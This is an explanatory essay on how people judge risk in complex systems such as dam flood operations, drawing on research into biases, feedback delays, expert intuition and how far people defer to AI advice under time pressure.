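# Human judgement of risk in complex environments, and how the speed of AI can push it aside

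## What is a judgement of risk, and what changes when a machine assesses it first?

Judging a risk means working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and then deciding whether to go ahead. Engineers do this when they open the gates of a dam, doctors when they order a biopsy, and military commanders when they order a strike. In many such jobs, software now assesses the risk first and gives the person a score, ranking, classification or recommendation before they have formed a view. These decision-support systems leave the formal decision with the person. The worry is that as machine assessments become faster and more numerous, people will keep approving decisions without judging the risks themselves, and that more will come to depend on each decision.

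### Risk and uncertainty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five widely used technical meanings of the word "risk". It can mean an unwanted event, the cause of that event, the event's probability, or that probability multiplied by some measure of the event's severity. The fifth meaning is from decision theory, where people decide "under risk" when they know the probabilities.

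In many disciplines, the standard meaning of risk is expected loss, which doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from a smaller, likelier one. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, but few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, instead defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of something that could happen, its likelihood and its consequences. In this sense, the risk of a decision is its possible losses and how likely each one is. Kaplan and Garrick also observed that nobody can avoid risk, only choose between risks. Keeping a dam's gates shut, for example, is also a decision with possible losses.

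Often nobody knows the likelihoods. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where one knows, by calculation or from past records, how outcomes are spread over a group of similar instances, as an insurer does with thousands of similar houses. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group, such as founding a business without precedent. Knight added that for a single decision the difference hardly affects conduct, because in both cases the person turns an opinion into odds and acts on them. Risk and uncertainty are therefore easy to confuse.

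Risk, where the probabilities are known, is hard to separate from uncertainty outside textbook cases with fair dice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty, and treating the probabilities as known is a choice to simplify. That choice is reasonable for the failure rate of a component with a long service record, but much less so for a new type of component. When software reports a single figure, its builders have usually made that choice already, and the person reading the figure may not notice.

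### What makes an environment complex

An environment is complex when its parts affect one another, with delays, feedback and effects out of proportion to their causes. A reservoir in flood season has all of these features. Wivenhoe and Somerset, two dams upstream of Brisbane, Australia, provide most of the region's water storage and also hold back floods. Seqwater, the public authority that owns the dams, sets out the rules for releasing water from them in its *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation at Wivenhoe Dam and Somerset* (2024).

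The dam's engineers watch the flow at Moggill, a point on the river above the city centre, as their main indicator of damage downstream. Water reaches Moggill from the dam, two large tributaries and local runoff at different times. A change at the gates takes around 16 hours to affect the flow at Moggill. Each release also feeds back into later decisions, because it changes the predicted peak level of the lake, which determines the flow the engineers should aim for.

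Damage grows much faster than the flow of water. Seqwater expects flooding at around 100 homes and businesses when the flow is 2,000 to 3,000 cubic metres a second, and at more than 10,000 when it is 7,000 to 10,000. The most extreme case is a dam failure. Seqwater estimates that about 980 millimetres of rain in 48 hours could raise the water behind Wivenhoe Dam to the level above which the dam might fail suddenly, and puts the annual chance of such rain at about 1 in 500,000. Rainfall records are far too short to check that figure by counting, so in Knight's terms it is closer to uncertainty than to risk.

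The sociologist Charles Perrow paired complexity with tight coupling, where one step follows another with little slack for recovery. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) applies the idea to military command. Managers of a system with both properties face conflicting demands. Complexity makes failures hard to foresee and calls for decisions by people close to the problem, while tight coupling calls for swift central control.

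### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) distinguishes prediction from judgement. Prediction uses available information to generate missing information about what is the case or what will happen. Judgement, as the paper uses the term, is working out what each action would be worth in each possible situation, which takes time and effort.

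One of their examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software estimates a 2% chance of fraud and that a fraudulent payment would cost the bank $500. Approving then has an expected loss of $10. If turning away an honest customer costs $5, refusing has an expected loss of $4.90, so the bank should refuse. If turning one away costs $20 in lost business, the expected loss from refusing rises to $19.60, and the bank should approve. The decision changes even though the prediction is the same. In radiology, a program might estimate that a mass in the liver has a one-in-three chance of being malignant, and the doctor still has to weigh what a biopsy would mean for the patient if the mass is malignant and if it is benign.

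The person making the decision also has to decide how much to trust the prediction and whether to act on it. Judgement in the full sense includes these questions as well as the value of the outcomes.

If the engineers at Wivenhoe knew exactly how much water would arrive, where and when, part of their difficulty would disappear. They could release drinking water ahead of the storm, certain that rain would replace it, and would not need to keep room in the lake for rain that might never fall. But the largest flood that Seqwater treats as physically possible would bring four to five times the volume of the two dams' flood storage, and the excess would still have to flow downstream. Even in a much smaller flood, releasing water early can flood rural bridges and cut off the people who use them, while waiting keeps the bridges open for a time but may send a higher peak through the city.

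Someone has to rank these losses. Seqwater puts the survival of the dams first and a full water supply at the end of the flood second, ahead of reducing downstream flooding and protecting the river environment. The manual in force during Brisbane's 2011 flood ranked protecting urban areas second, according to *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (2021). A better forecast could not have settled which order was right. Seqwater notes that any material change to the procedures improves the outcome of some floods and worsens that of others. The Queensland government chose between the options in 2014.

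Agrawal and colleagues assumed in their model that only people can supply judgement, but a current chatbot will readily rank the losses if asked. The distinction between prediction and judgement still holds, because how the river will behave and whose losses matter most are separate questions, even if a machine answers both.

### One turn of the decision loop

Decisions of this kind recur. John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, described the cycle as observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and military writers call it the OODA loop. Critics find it too simple and too preoccupied with speed. Johnson defends it as an analogy and emphasizes orientation, or interpretation, the step in which people use experience and context to make sense of what they observe.

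In a Brisbane flood, the loop begins with several hundred sensors that send in rainfall and water levels by radio. The machine assessment enters at the next step, interpretation. Nine computer models predict flows from the rainfall, and another program shows how a proposed series of releases would affect the lakes and the flow at Moggill. The engineers try different series until one satisfies the rules, and they can adjust the models where predicted and observed levels disagree. The senior engineer on duty then approves a release plan, and operators at the dams move the gates. The cycle repeats many times in one flood as new readings arrive.

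Seqwater lists factors its engineers may weigh before deciding, including the time available, the consequences of the decision, the reliability of the data and any conflict between the figures and what staff at the dam report. For difficult decisions, they can consult colleagues who are off shift. This weighing and consulting takes time, and it is the part of the loop that faster software does not speed up. Knight had already remarked that accuracy and speed of judgement are more or less independent abilities.

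Seqwater also limits what the machine contributes. Its engineers base release plans on rain that has already fallen and treat rainfall forecasts only as background, because errors in the predicted amount, place and timing of rain are too large. The operators of Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, do use forecasts to plan releases. *A Risk-Based Decision Support System for Flood Operations of Lake Mendocino* (Delaney, Konieczki and colleagues, 2020) describes their software, which uses ensemble forecasts, or sets of simulated versions of the next 15 days. According to CW3E's *Reservoir Management Tools*, the software runs each version separately, calculates the risk of reaching critical thresholds and works out a release based on that risk, with new forecasts up to four times a day. Delaney and colleagues report that the first season supported earlier findings of a more reliable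 water supply without added flood risk downstream.

At Wivenhoe, engineers propose releases and the software predicts their effects. At Lake Mendocino, the calculation includes a proposed release, so the person starts with an answer and has to find reasons to change it. An engineer who sees the machine's result before reading the gauges and forming an expectation has nothing independent to compare it with. It takes an experiment to find out whether seeing the result first changes decisions.

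### Where the person stands

People can hold one of three positions in such a loop. They can approve each action before it happens, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". Wivenhoe's release plans work this way.

People are "on the loop" when they supervise a machine as it acts and can stop it. If software moved the gates at Wivenhoe and an engineer only watched, she would have to notice a bad release, understand it and stop it before too much water had gone, because released water can't be recovered.

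People can also set limits beforehand and leave the decisions during an event to a rule or a machine. Many Californian reservoirs follow fixed seasonal rule curves, which generally require operators to release wet-season inflows and so leave less water for the dry season. Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues point out that these curves are based on past floods and that climate change is shifting the seasons. Such limits require no thought during a flood, but the people who set them must have foreseen the situation.

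Real arrangements mix these positions. Wivenhoe's engineers approve each plan, but they work within an order of priorities fixed in advance. If they lose contact with the dam, the supervisor on site takes over and follows tables of gate settings that Seqwater drew up for that situation.

A person in a position to check a machine's assessment may still rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an engineer approves a release plan because the software recommends it, although the gauges plainly contradict the prediction. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output although it is more accurate than one's own judgement. For example, an engineer who saw a model fail once may now overrule it with his own estimates, which have a worse record.

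### The argument in five claims

The worry about fast machine assessment is really a chain of claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. People judge risks in complex environments poorly.
2. When a machine assesses a risk first, its assessment displaces the person's own judgement.
3. Short time makes this displacement worse.
4. The stakes rise, so that decisions come to carry larger and less reversible losses.
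5. Design can prevent this, by giving people enough time, information and authority to change the outcome.

The second claim could be true but harmless if the machine assesses risk more accurately than people do. The fourth could be false even if the first three are true, for instance if people use faster assessments to catch dangers earlier.

The first claim is also in tension with the wish, behind the fifth, to keep people deciding. If people judge complex risks poorly, displacing their judgement might make decisions safer, and a design that protects it might protect a source of error. In *How computers and humans can work together most effectively*, Fenton O’Creevy proposes giving computers the "small world" problems, where the options and odds are known or knowable, and people the "large world" ones, where the odds are unknown and the past is a poor guide. He offers no data for this,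 and according to the first claim, people do badly on large world problems.

The distinction between prediction and judgement is a better answer, but an incomplete one. People may be bad at estimating the chance of a flood and still be the right ones to decide which losses a city should accept. But judgement also includes deciding how far to trust a prediction, and people probably can't do that well without some grasp of the odds.

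## How well do people judge risk in complex systems?

The first claim in the argument is that people judge risks in complex environments poorly. Psychologists have tested parts of it since the 1970s, with tasks that range from comparing two causes of death to running a simulated town for ten years. In most of these tasks people make large errors, which tend to be in the same direction. But researchers still dispute the causes, and some professionals judge certain risks very well.

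### How common is a danger?

To judge even a single risk, people need some idea of how often the bad outcome happens. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to compare causes of death in the United States. For each of 106 pairs, participants chose the more likely cause and estimated how many times more likely it was.

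Most people chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but some of the mistakes were enormous. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members thought stroke was the likelier cause. On average, the students put accidents 25 times ahead. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many. Sometimes they had the order right and the size wrong. Motor vehicle accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, and the students' average answer was 356 times. (These averages are geometric means, which limit the pull of a few huge answers.)

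Over five experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues found two biases in how people judge the frequency of causes of death. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also exaggerated some causes and played down others that were equally frequent. The researchers suggested that the second bias came from the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Newspapers seemed a likely source of such examples. Homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide, but the local paper reported it 9.6 times as often. Participants did no better when they were told about the biases and instructed to avoid them.

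Textbooks have since repeated the claim that newspapers over-report dramatic deaths and that people overestimate them, but only the first half has held up. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) found two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates for the same causes of death, and analysed them together with the original American data. In all three datasets, the media gave too much space to dramatic deaths and too little to undramatic ones. People's estimates showed the same bias only in the American data, and the combined data favoured the conclusion that people have no such bias. His further analyses suggested that people draw on deaths in their own social circle more than on the news.

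These samples were small, with 45 to 85 people giving estimates in each. Pachur also compared only the order in which people ranked the causes, which he describes as a conservative measure. His result therefore doesn't test the first bias, because people can squeeze all their estimates towards the middle and still rank the causes correctly. The part of the original finding that remains is that people know roughly which dangers are more common but are poor at saying by how much. This matters for decisions, because an engineer who knows that pumps fail more often than valves, but not whether it is twice or two hundred times as often, can't tell how much to spend on spare pumps.

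### Rare events

People give a rare disaster too much or too little weight depending on how they learned about it. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave two groups the same choices between gambles. One group read the odds. The other group saw only two buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn from the gamble behind that button. People in this second group could click as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

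In one problem, participants could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who had read the odds, but only 28% of those who had learned by clicking.

The most likely reason is that many of them had never seen the large loss. Participants typically clicked about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per button. If a loss has a 10% chance of appearing on each click, the chance of not seeing it in seven clicks is 0.9^7, or about 48%. The dangerous button would therefore have looked safe to nearly half of the people who clicked it that often.

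Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined studies of this kind in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap between choices made after reading about risks and choices made after experiencing them was robust, though its size depended on the kind of choice. Its largest cause was that people relied on small samples of experience. The gap remained when people had seen the rare event about as often as its probability would predict, so something about how people use experience also contributes.

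An operator who learns about risk mainly by running a dangerous system may have twenty years without an accident behind her. That is a long record by human standards, but she can learn almost nothing from it about an accident that happens once in a thousand years. An engineer at Wivenhoe Dam, for example, will probably never see rain extreme enough to threaten the dam. People who instead read the odds of such an event often give the small probability too much weight.

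### Risks that add up

Many decisions with a small chance of disaster come in long series. Suppose that each decision carries a 1% chance of disaster and that the decisions are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in the next. The chance of getting through one decision safely is 0.99. The chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. For 100 decisions it is 0.99^100, or about 36.6%, so the chance of at least one disaster is

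1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63.4%.

If each decision carries an independent 1% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident passes one half at the 69th decision. A team that makes one such decision a week reaches 100 decisions in about two years, while a team that makes one every hour reaches 100 in just over four days. Making decisions faster therefore raises the risk per month even when no single decision becomes riskier.

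This result assumes the decisions are independent. If all 100 rely on the same faulty sensor, they may go wrong together or not at all. In the extreme case, the chance of any disaster stays at 1%, but the disaster would be a hundred times as large. The expected number of failures is one whether or not the decisions are independent.

People are bad at estimating how the probabilities of single steps combine. In experiments that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, participants could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the first bet, although the second has a 52% chance of winning. They also preferred betting on red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to the even bet. Tversky and Kahneman, who discussed the experiment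 in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), concluded that people start from the probability of a single step and don't adjust it far enough. So a plan that needs many steps to succeed looks safer than it is, and so does a complex system that fails if any one of its many parts fails.

Telling people the total risk of a repeated activity, rather than the risk each time, can change what they intend to do. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) put the risk of a car trip at about one in 3.5 million for death and one in 100,000 for disabling injury. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, the chances are about 1% for death and 33% for disabling injury. The two sets of figures are mathematically equivalent, but people who read the lifetime figures did not have to do the calculation. About four in ten of them said they expected to wear seat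 belts more, compared with about one in ten who read the single-trip figures, though the study measured only stated intentions.

### Systems that respond to decisions

In all the tasks so far, the danger stays the same whatever people do. In a complex environment, each decision changes the situation in which people make the next one. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a board game to measure how people cope with this.

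The beer distribution game has four players, who run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills orders from the next player down the chain and decides how much to order from the next one up. The beer takes several weeks to arrive. Each case in storage costs $0.50 a week and each unfilled order costs $1. Customers' demand changes only once, from four cases a week to eight.

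That single step disrupted the whole supply chain. When stock ran low, players ordered more beer. It did not come at once, so they ordered again, and weeks later all of it arrived. The swings in orders grew larger from the shop up to the factory. In the eleven games Sterman analysed, the average team's costs were about ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

Sterman concluded that the losses arose mainly because players largely ignored beer they had ordered but not yet received. He also asked players afterwards to sketch customer demand. It had changed only once, but most drew it rising and falling, attributing to customers swings that the players themselves had caused.

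Part of the difficulty is that people misjudge how quantities accumulate, even when the task involves no delays or decisions. Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, gave business students graphs of water flowing into and out of a tub and asked them to draw the level over time. Many could not, although the task needs only addition and subtraction. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, showed people a graph of how many customers entered and left a department store each minute. Nearly everyone could say when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the most people were inside, which is when the number leaving overtakes the number entering.

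Many participants seem to have assumed that the total follows the inflow, so that the store is fullest when the most people are coming in. Changing the graph, the story or the incentives did little to help. The same mistake would be dangerous at a reservoir, where the water keeps rising after the worst of the rain has passed, for as long as more enters than leaves. Someone who expects the level to fall with the rain would close the gates too early.

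Feedback can also make things grow exponentially, as when each infected person infects several others. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people the start of such series and asked them to predict how they would continue. A series that starts 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 multiplies by about 2.7 at each step and reaches about 22,000 five steps later. In some conditions, two-thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities made a difference. Intuitive estimates of such risks are therefore likely to be too low, leaving people less time to act than they think.

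The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner combined these features in simulated communities, which he described in *The Logic of Failure*. In his best-known study, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town with a factory, housing, schools and public finances that all affected one another. The mayors had almost unlimited powers. Some made the town richer, and others nearly ruined it.

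Dörner found that the successful mayors made more decisions, asked why things happened as well as what was happening, and checked whether their measures had worked. The unsuccessful ones moved from problem to problem, or settled on one they knew how to solve and neglected the rest. Many treated a measure as finished once they had ordered it.

His results also show how much individuals differ, which the averages from the other experiments don't show. Neither the mayors of Lohhausen nor most of Sterman's players had years of practice in the system they were running. The mayors had to discover its rules during the experiment, whereas a real factory manager already knows how long deliveries take. The experiments are good evidence that people start out badly in such systems, but whether they improve depends on what they can learn from the system.

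### Why delayed feedback makes learning hard

To learn from a bad result, a person has to connect it to the decision that caused it. This is easy when the result comes at once, because only one decision is recent enough to be the cause. When the result comes ten decisions later, any of the ten, some combination of them, or an outside event could be responsible. Researchers who train software by trial and error call this the credit assignment problem. Early signs can also be misleading. In the beer game, a player who has just ordered far too much still has an empty warehouse, so the order looks too small until the deliveries arrive.

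An error has more possible causes when more advisers are involved. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Each player commanded five aircraft and decided once a minute, for up to seven minutes, how many would attack the enemy's carrier and how many would defend their own. One AI program advised on attack and another on defence, and players were free to ignore both. The analysis included 26 players, who each played six games and saw a final score at the end of each game.

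The defence program recommended sending aircraft out early and in groups, but players who sent them later and one after another tended to score higher. The timing of attacks mattered less, so after a bad game players should have looked first at the timing of their defence. Instead, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and kept their defence much the same. After good games they mostly kept their timing. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players felt they had lost because they had too few defenders, and held aircraft back from the attack because that seemed the most obvious remedy.

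This result fits the beer game, where players also corrected the wrong thing, but it is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Every player saw the final score only at the end, so there was no group with quicker feedback for comparison. A running score stayed on the screen throughout, so the feedback was only partly delayed. The games varied in difficulty, so a player could lose a hard game without having made any particular mistake. Parakh and Feigh inferred whom the players blamed mainly from what they changed in the next game. Players had only 30 seconds for each decision, and time pressure itself affects judgement. The experiment shows that people changed the less important of two things after a failure, but not how much of that was due to the delay or to the number of advisers.

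Real systems are often harder to learn from than these games because people never see some of the results. A bank that refuses a card payment seldom finds out whether the payment was legitimate. An engineer who orders a precautionary shutdown doesn't learn whether an accident would have happened without it. People in such jobs can gain decades of experience but see the consequences of their decisions mainly when they let something go ahead.

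### Is the difficulty risk or complexity?

For decades, most economists and psychologists have used prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, to explain odd choices between gambles. The theory describes a fourfold pattern, in which people pay too much for a small chance of winning and too little for a large one, and pay too much to escape a small chance of losing and too little to escape a large one. It also describes loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Many researchers read both as facts about how people feel about risk.

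Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the same patterns appear without any risk. He showed participants sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes with $25 in each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, the participant would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the other version, the "deterministic mirror", the participant would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. The two versions look alike and need much the same arithmetic, but a mirror has a correct price, and a participant who names a different one gives up money.

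In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online stated what each of 12 lotteries and 12 mirrors was worth to them. The fourfold pattern was on average 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong, although the mirrors offered almost no way to lose. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to show the pattern more strongly with lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. For 59% of participants, the pattern was present in mirrors and no stronger in lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make when something is hard to value.

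Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) published their criticism in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the questions checking that they understood the boxes. The remaining 25% largely valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Uri Simonsohn set out the argument in more detail on the research blog Data Colada. In Oprea's studies, 21% of participants gave answers that made no sense, such as paying more for 10% of $25 than for 90% of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments by other researchers. Such confusion can produce results that look like prospect theory. People who answer at random will tend to name a price near the middle of the scale, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25, worth $2.50 on average, and too low for a 90% chance,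 worth $22.50. Careless answers alone would therefore produce the fourfold pattern for gains, in both mirrors and lotteries.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the result depends on which average is used. His critics had used the median, or middle value. When he took the mean for the same error-free participants, the pattern still appeared in the mirrors and was statistically significant in every task. Most people in this group may have priced a given mirror correctly, but those who missed did so in the direction of prospect theory about three-quarters of the time. In his shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, he added that the questions were meant to train participants, not test them. Participants received corrections, and their error rate fell sharply from one question to the next. He also argued that the mirrors were designed to measure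 the careless shortcuts that Simonsohn counts as measurement error.

In July 2025 the critics revised their paper. According to the new abstract, which Wu (2025) circulated as *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, noisy answers also produce the correlation between mirrors and lotteries, on which Oprea had based much of his case. Simpler experiments, in which people choose between two options instead of naming a price, have given conflicting results. Data Colada reports that people treated lotteries and mirrors very differently in an experiment by George Wu, one of the critics. Oprea cites a similar experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which the choices were nearly identical.

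This dispute is partly about terminology. Both sides accept that people who find a valuation too hard, or don't make the effort, give answers that err in a predictable direction. They disagree about how common this was in the hundreds of older studies behind prospect theory. Oprea's data can't settle that if his tasks were more confusing than the older ones, as the high rate of senseless answers suggests. His paper therefore doesn't prove that attitudes to risk are mostly mistakes, but it does give good reason to expect similar errors in any valuation that requires combining many figures, whether or not the figures involve chance.

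Mistakes about risk and preferences about risk call for different responses. If a hospital manager spends a lot to remove a small risk because she has miscalculated, a clearer presentation should change her mind. But she may instead care more about the loss than its expected value suggests, which is a value judgement that nobody has grounds to correct.

Oprea's boxes are complex only in that they are laborious to add up. Unlike the parts of a complex environment, they don't affect one another. *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023) used a search task that came closer to such an environment. Participants turned two dials with 24 positions each to find the best of 576 combinations, and the effect of one dial depended on the position of the other. They searched twice alone and twice with an AI helper that controlled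 one dial. Some saw their scores as gains and others as losses, and some knew the best possible score in advance.

Both differences affected how people worked with the helper, and both predicted how well people chose. Some participants, particularly those who saw their scores as losses, relied on the helper too much and did worse as a result. Errors known from simple gambles and guesses can therefore carry over to tasks with interacting parts, at least when people share the work with a machine.

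### When intuition works

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has long objected to the view that human judgement is full of errors. He argues that experimenters mostly set problems with known odds, where calculation is bound to work best, while people have to act without knowing the odds. In those conditions, a simple rule can outperform an elaborate method. An elaborate method has to estimate many quantities from past data, and when data are scarce, its estimates can reflect chance events rather than lasting patterns. A simple rule is less prone to this error because it ignores most of the data.

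Gigerenzer's favourite example comes from investment. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 mathematical methods for dividing money among assets with the rule of putting an equal share into each. None of the 14 did consistently better on new data. They estimated that the standard method would need about 250 years of monthly data to outperform an equal split among 25 assets. In *Homo heuristicus in the financial world*, Neth, Meder and colleagues (2014), including Gigerenzer, applied this approach to finance more widely. In their subtitle, they propose a move from managing risk to managing uncertainty, which follows Knight's distinction between the two.

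The investment result shows that some simple rules work very well, but not that people choose the right ones. Players in the beer game also followed a simple rule of ordering more when stock is low. This works well for a supermarket shopper, who takes the goods home the same day, but with several weeks between order and delivery, it produced costs ten times higher than necessary. Gigerenzer would agree that a rule is only as good as its fit with the environment, and he calls this fit ecological rationality. But people who can't see the delays and feedback in a system will have trouble telling whether their rule fits it.

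Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein addressed the question by looking at experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant ordered his crew out of a burning house because something felt wrong, and the floor collapsed moments later. The fire was in the basement, so the room was hotter and quieter than a kitchen fire would have made it. The lieutenant had noticed the mismatch but could not say what it was.

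The two men expected to disagree and found that they mostly didn't. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough that what people can observe is a reliable guide to what will happen next.
2. People have had long practice in it, with feedback that is prompt and clear enough for them to learn those regularities.

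An environment can be regular and still involve chance. Poker depends partly on luck, but the odds are stable and a good player can learn them. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence in an intuition does not show that the two conditions have been met, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition that has no basis.

Forecasting tomorrow's rain meets both conditions, because the atmosphere behaves regularly over a day and forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in the 1970s that the probabilities American forecasters gave were very accurate. When they gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained on about 30% of those days. The forecasters used output from computer models, so their judgement was not entirely unaided, but the result shows that people can learn to put accurate numbers on a risk. Firefighting also largely meets the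 conditions, since fires follow physical laws and a commander sees within minutes whether the water is working.

Picking individual shares and predicting politics years ahead fail the first condition, and practice can't make up for that. In medicine, feedback differs between specialties, even within one hospital. An anaesthetist who gives too much of a drug sees the patient's blood pressure change almost at once. A radiologist works with images that are just as informative but may never hear whether the diagnosis was correct. According to Kahneman and Klein, the same person can have sound intuitions about some parts of a job but not others. A psychotherapist, for example, sees how a patient reacts to a remark but rarely learns how the patient is doing five years later.

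The engineers at Wivenhoe are in a similar position. In a moderate flood, they can check their prediction of the downstream flow within a day of adjusting the gates, and the river's physics doesn't change from one flood to the next. This feedback is slower than in firefighting, but it is clear, and a simulator can add practice between floods. Very large floods are too rare for anyone to practise on, and the dam would fail at most once. An engineer could therefore have sound intuitions about the next gate change but unreliable ones about whether the dam will hold, and feel equally confident about both.

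## What happens to a person's judgement when the machine assesses first and time is short?

An engineer who feels as sure of her bad intuitions as of her good ones has good reason to want a second opinion from software. The argument's second claim is that the software's assessment then displaces her own judgement, and its third is that time pressure makes this worse. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested both claims, usually by recording what people think before and after they see a machine's answer.

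### How far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an engineer at Wivenhoe expects the flow at Moggill to peak at 3,000 cubic metres a second. The software predicts 5,000, and she settles on 4,200. She has moved 1,200 of the 2,000 between her estimate and the software's, so her weight of advice is 1,200 / 2,000, or 0.6. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the software, 1 if she had adopted its figure, and negative if she had moved away from it. It is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

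A high weight is not a mistake in itself. If the engineer and the software both err at random, and independently of each other, the weight that makes her final estimate most accurate on average is

best weight = E² / (E² + M²)

where E is the typical size of the engineer's errors and M is the typical size of the machine's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If her errors are typically twice as large, it is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and an engineer who moved only 0.6 of the way trusted the software too little.

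Most people give human advisers less weight than that. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which people gave outside advice an average weight of about 0.3. The weight was about 0.45 in one set of experiments with advice from algorithms, and about 0.54 among general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk. People may therefore listen to machines more than to other people, but these figures come from different tasks and advisers of different quality.

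The formula also requires an estimate made before the person sees the machine's answer, and an engineer who sees the software's prediction first hasn't made one. Her final figure may then be affected by anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has seen and adjust it too little. To study what happens when the machine assesses first, researchers have to get the person's own judgement on another occasion, or compare people who saw the machine's answer with people who didn't.

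Weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the advice, whether the move helps or harms. A stricter test of automation bias, meaning excessive reliance on a machine, counts only cases in which a person judged correctly at first, received wrong advice and changed to a wrong answer. If the flow at Moggill really peaked at 3,100, the engineer's move to 4,200 would count, because it replaced a good forecast with a bad one. The test does not cover cases in which people overlook a danger when the machine raises no alarm.

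### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied advice in a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Respondents used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only part of the aircraft visible and 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

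In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an answer, and respondents could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn described some teammates as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and they randomized whether the advice was right.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers, and the advice was right or wrong at random, so it must have agreed with the respondent about half the time. Presumably nearly all the changes came when it disagreed, which would mean that people gave way in almost half of those rounds.

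People who did better in practice were less likely to change their answer after AI advice. Those with five correct practice answers switched 18% of the time, and those with none switched more than 25% of the time. Switching also varied with respondents' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, which Horowitz and Kahn combined into an index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

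These differences are small, and switching is not an error when the advice is right. The results for people who had done badly in practice are more telling. Among those who knew little about AI, switches corrected a mistake about as often as they introduced one. Among those who knew most, nearly 70% of switches were corrections. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped people choose when to follow it, although people who know about AI may differ in other ways too.

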